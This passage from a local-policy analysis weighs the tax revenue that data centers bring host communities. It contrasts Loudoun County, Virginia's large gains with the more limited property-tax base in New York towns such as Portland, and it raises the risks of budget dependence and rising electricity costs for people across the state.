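Kenwood could be affected even though EKG has not started building. The company hopes to open in December 2028, so it would probably buy most of its servers after the Legislature had a chance to act. EKG's estimate of $190 million in state and local taxes over ten years averages $19 million a year, but city officials should ask which taxes the company included and what exemptions it assumed.

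### Loudoun County as the favorable case

Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia's data center cluster, the largest in the world, is the strongest evidence that a host community can gain. Scott cites then-Governor Glenn Youngkin's figure of $733 million in tax revenue from data centers in fiscal year 2023. A more recent figure is nearly $1.3 billion, or 45% of the county's total revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal commentary that The Post-Journal summarized for readers near Portland. The commentary credits data centers with cutting property owners' taxes by nearly 30%.

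Those large benefits contradict the claim that data centers bring a community nothing. Portland has so much tax-exempt property that it has good reason to consider Loudoun's example. Smaller places have gained too. Meta's data center in DeKalb, Illinois, paid $31.5 million in local taxes, according to Scott. Even a small fraction of that would far exceed the $20,544.56 a year the golf course was bringing in.

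A New York town could not expect as much tax revenue from a data center as a Virginia county would get from the same one. Virginia's counties tax business equipment every year, including the servers that make up much of a data center's value. New York's property tax covers land, buildings and some built-in equipment, but generally not movable equipment such as servers. A New York town would therefore rely more on the building's assessed value, the town's share of any sales tax and any payments it could negotiate.

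Loudoun also benefits from scale. Northern Virginia has nearly 400 operating data centers, so losing one would not ruin the county's budget, although an industry-wide downturn could. In Portland, a single data center might become the town's largest taxpayer, and its closure would leave a serious gap in the budget. The town could reduce that risk by spending the revenue on one-time needs, such as the water project it failed to win a grant for, rather than on ongoing expenses.

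Loudoun County keeps its local tax revenue, but households across Virginia, including those in counties with no data centers, would pay the projected $33 a month increase in electric bills. The same could happen in New York. Albany and its schools would receive property tax from Kenwood, while any increase in wholesale power prices would affect people well beyond the city. Mike Lee, the board member from Pomfret who spoke at Portland's April meeting, had reason to worry about his town's energy costs, since Pomfret would get none of Portland's town tax.
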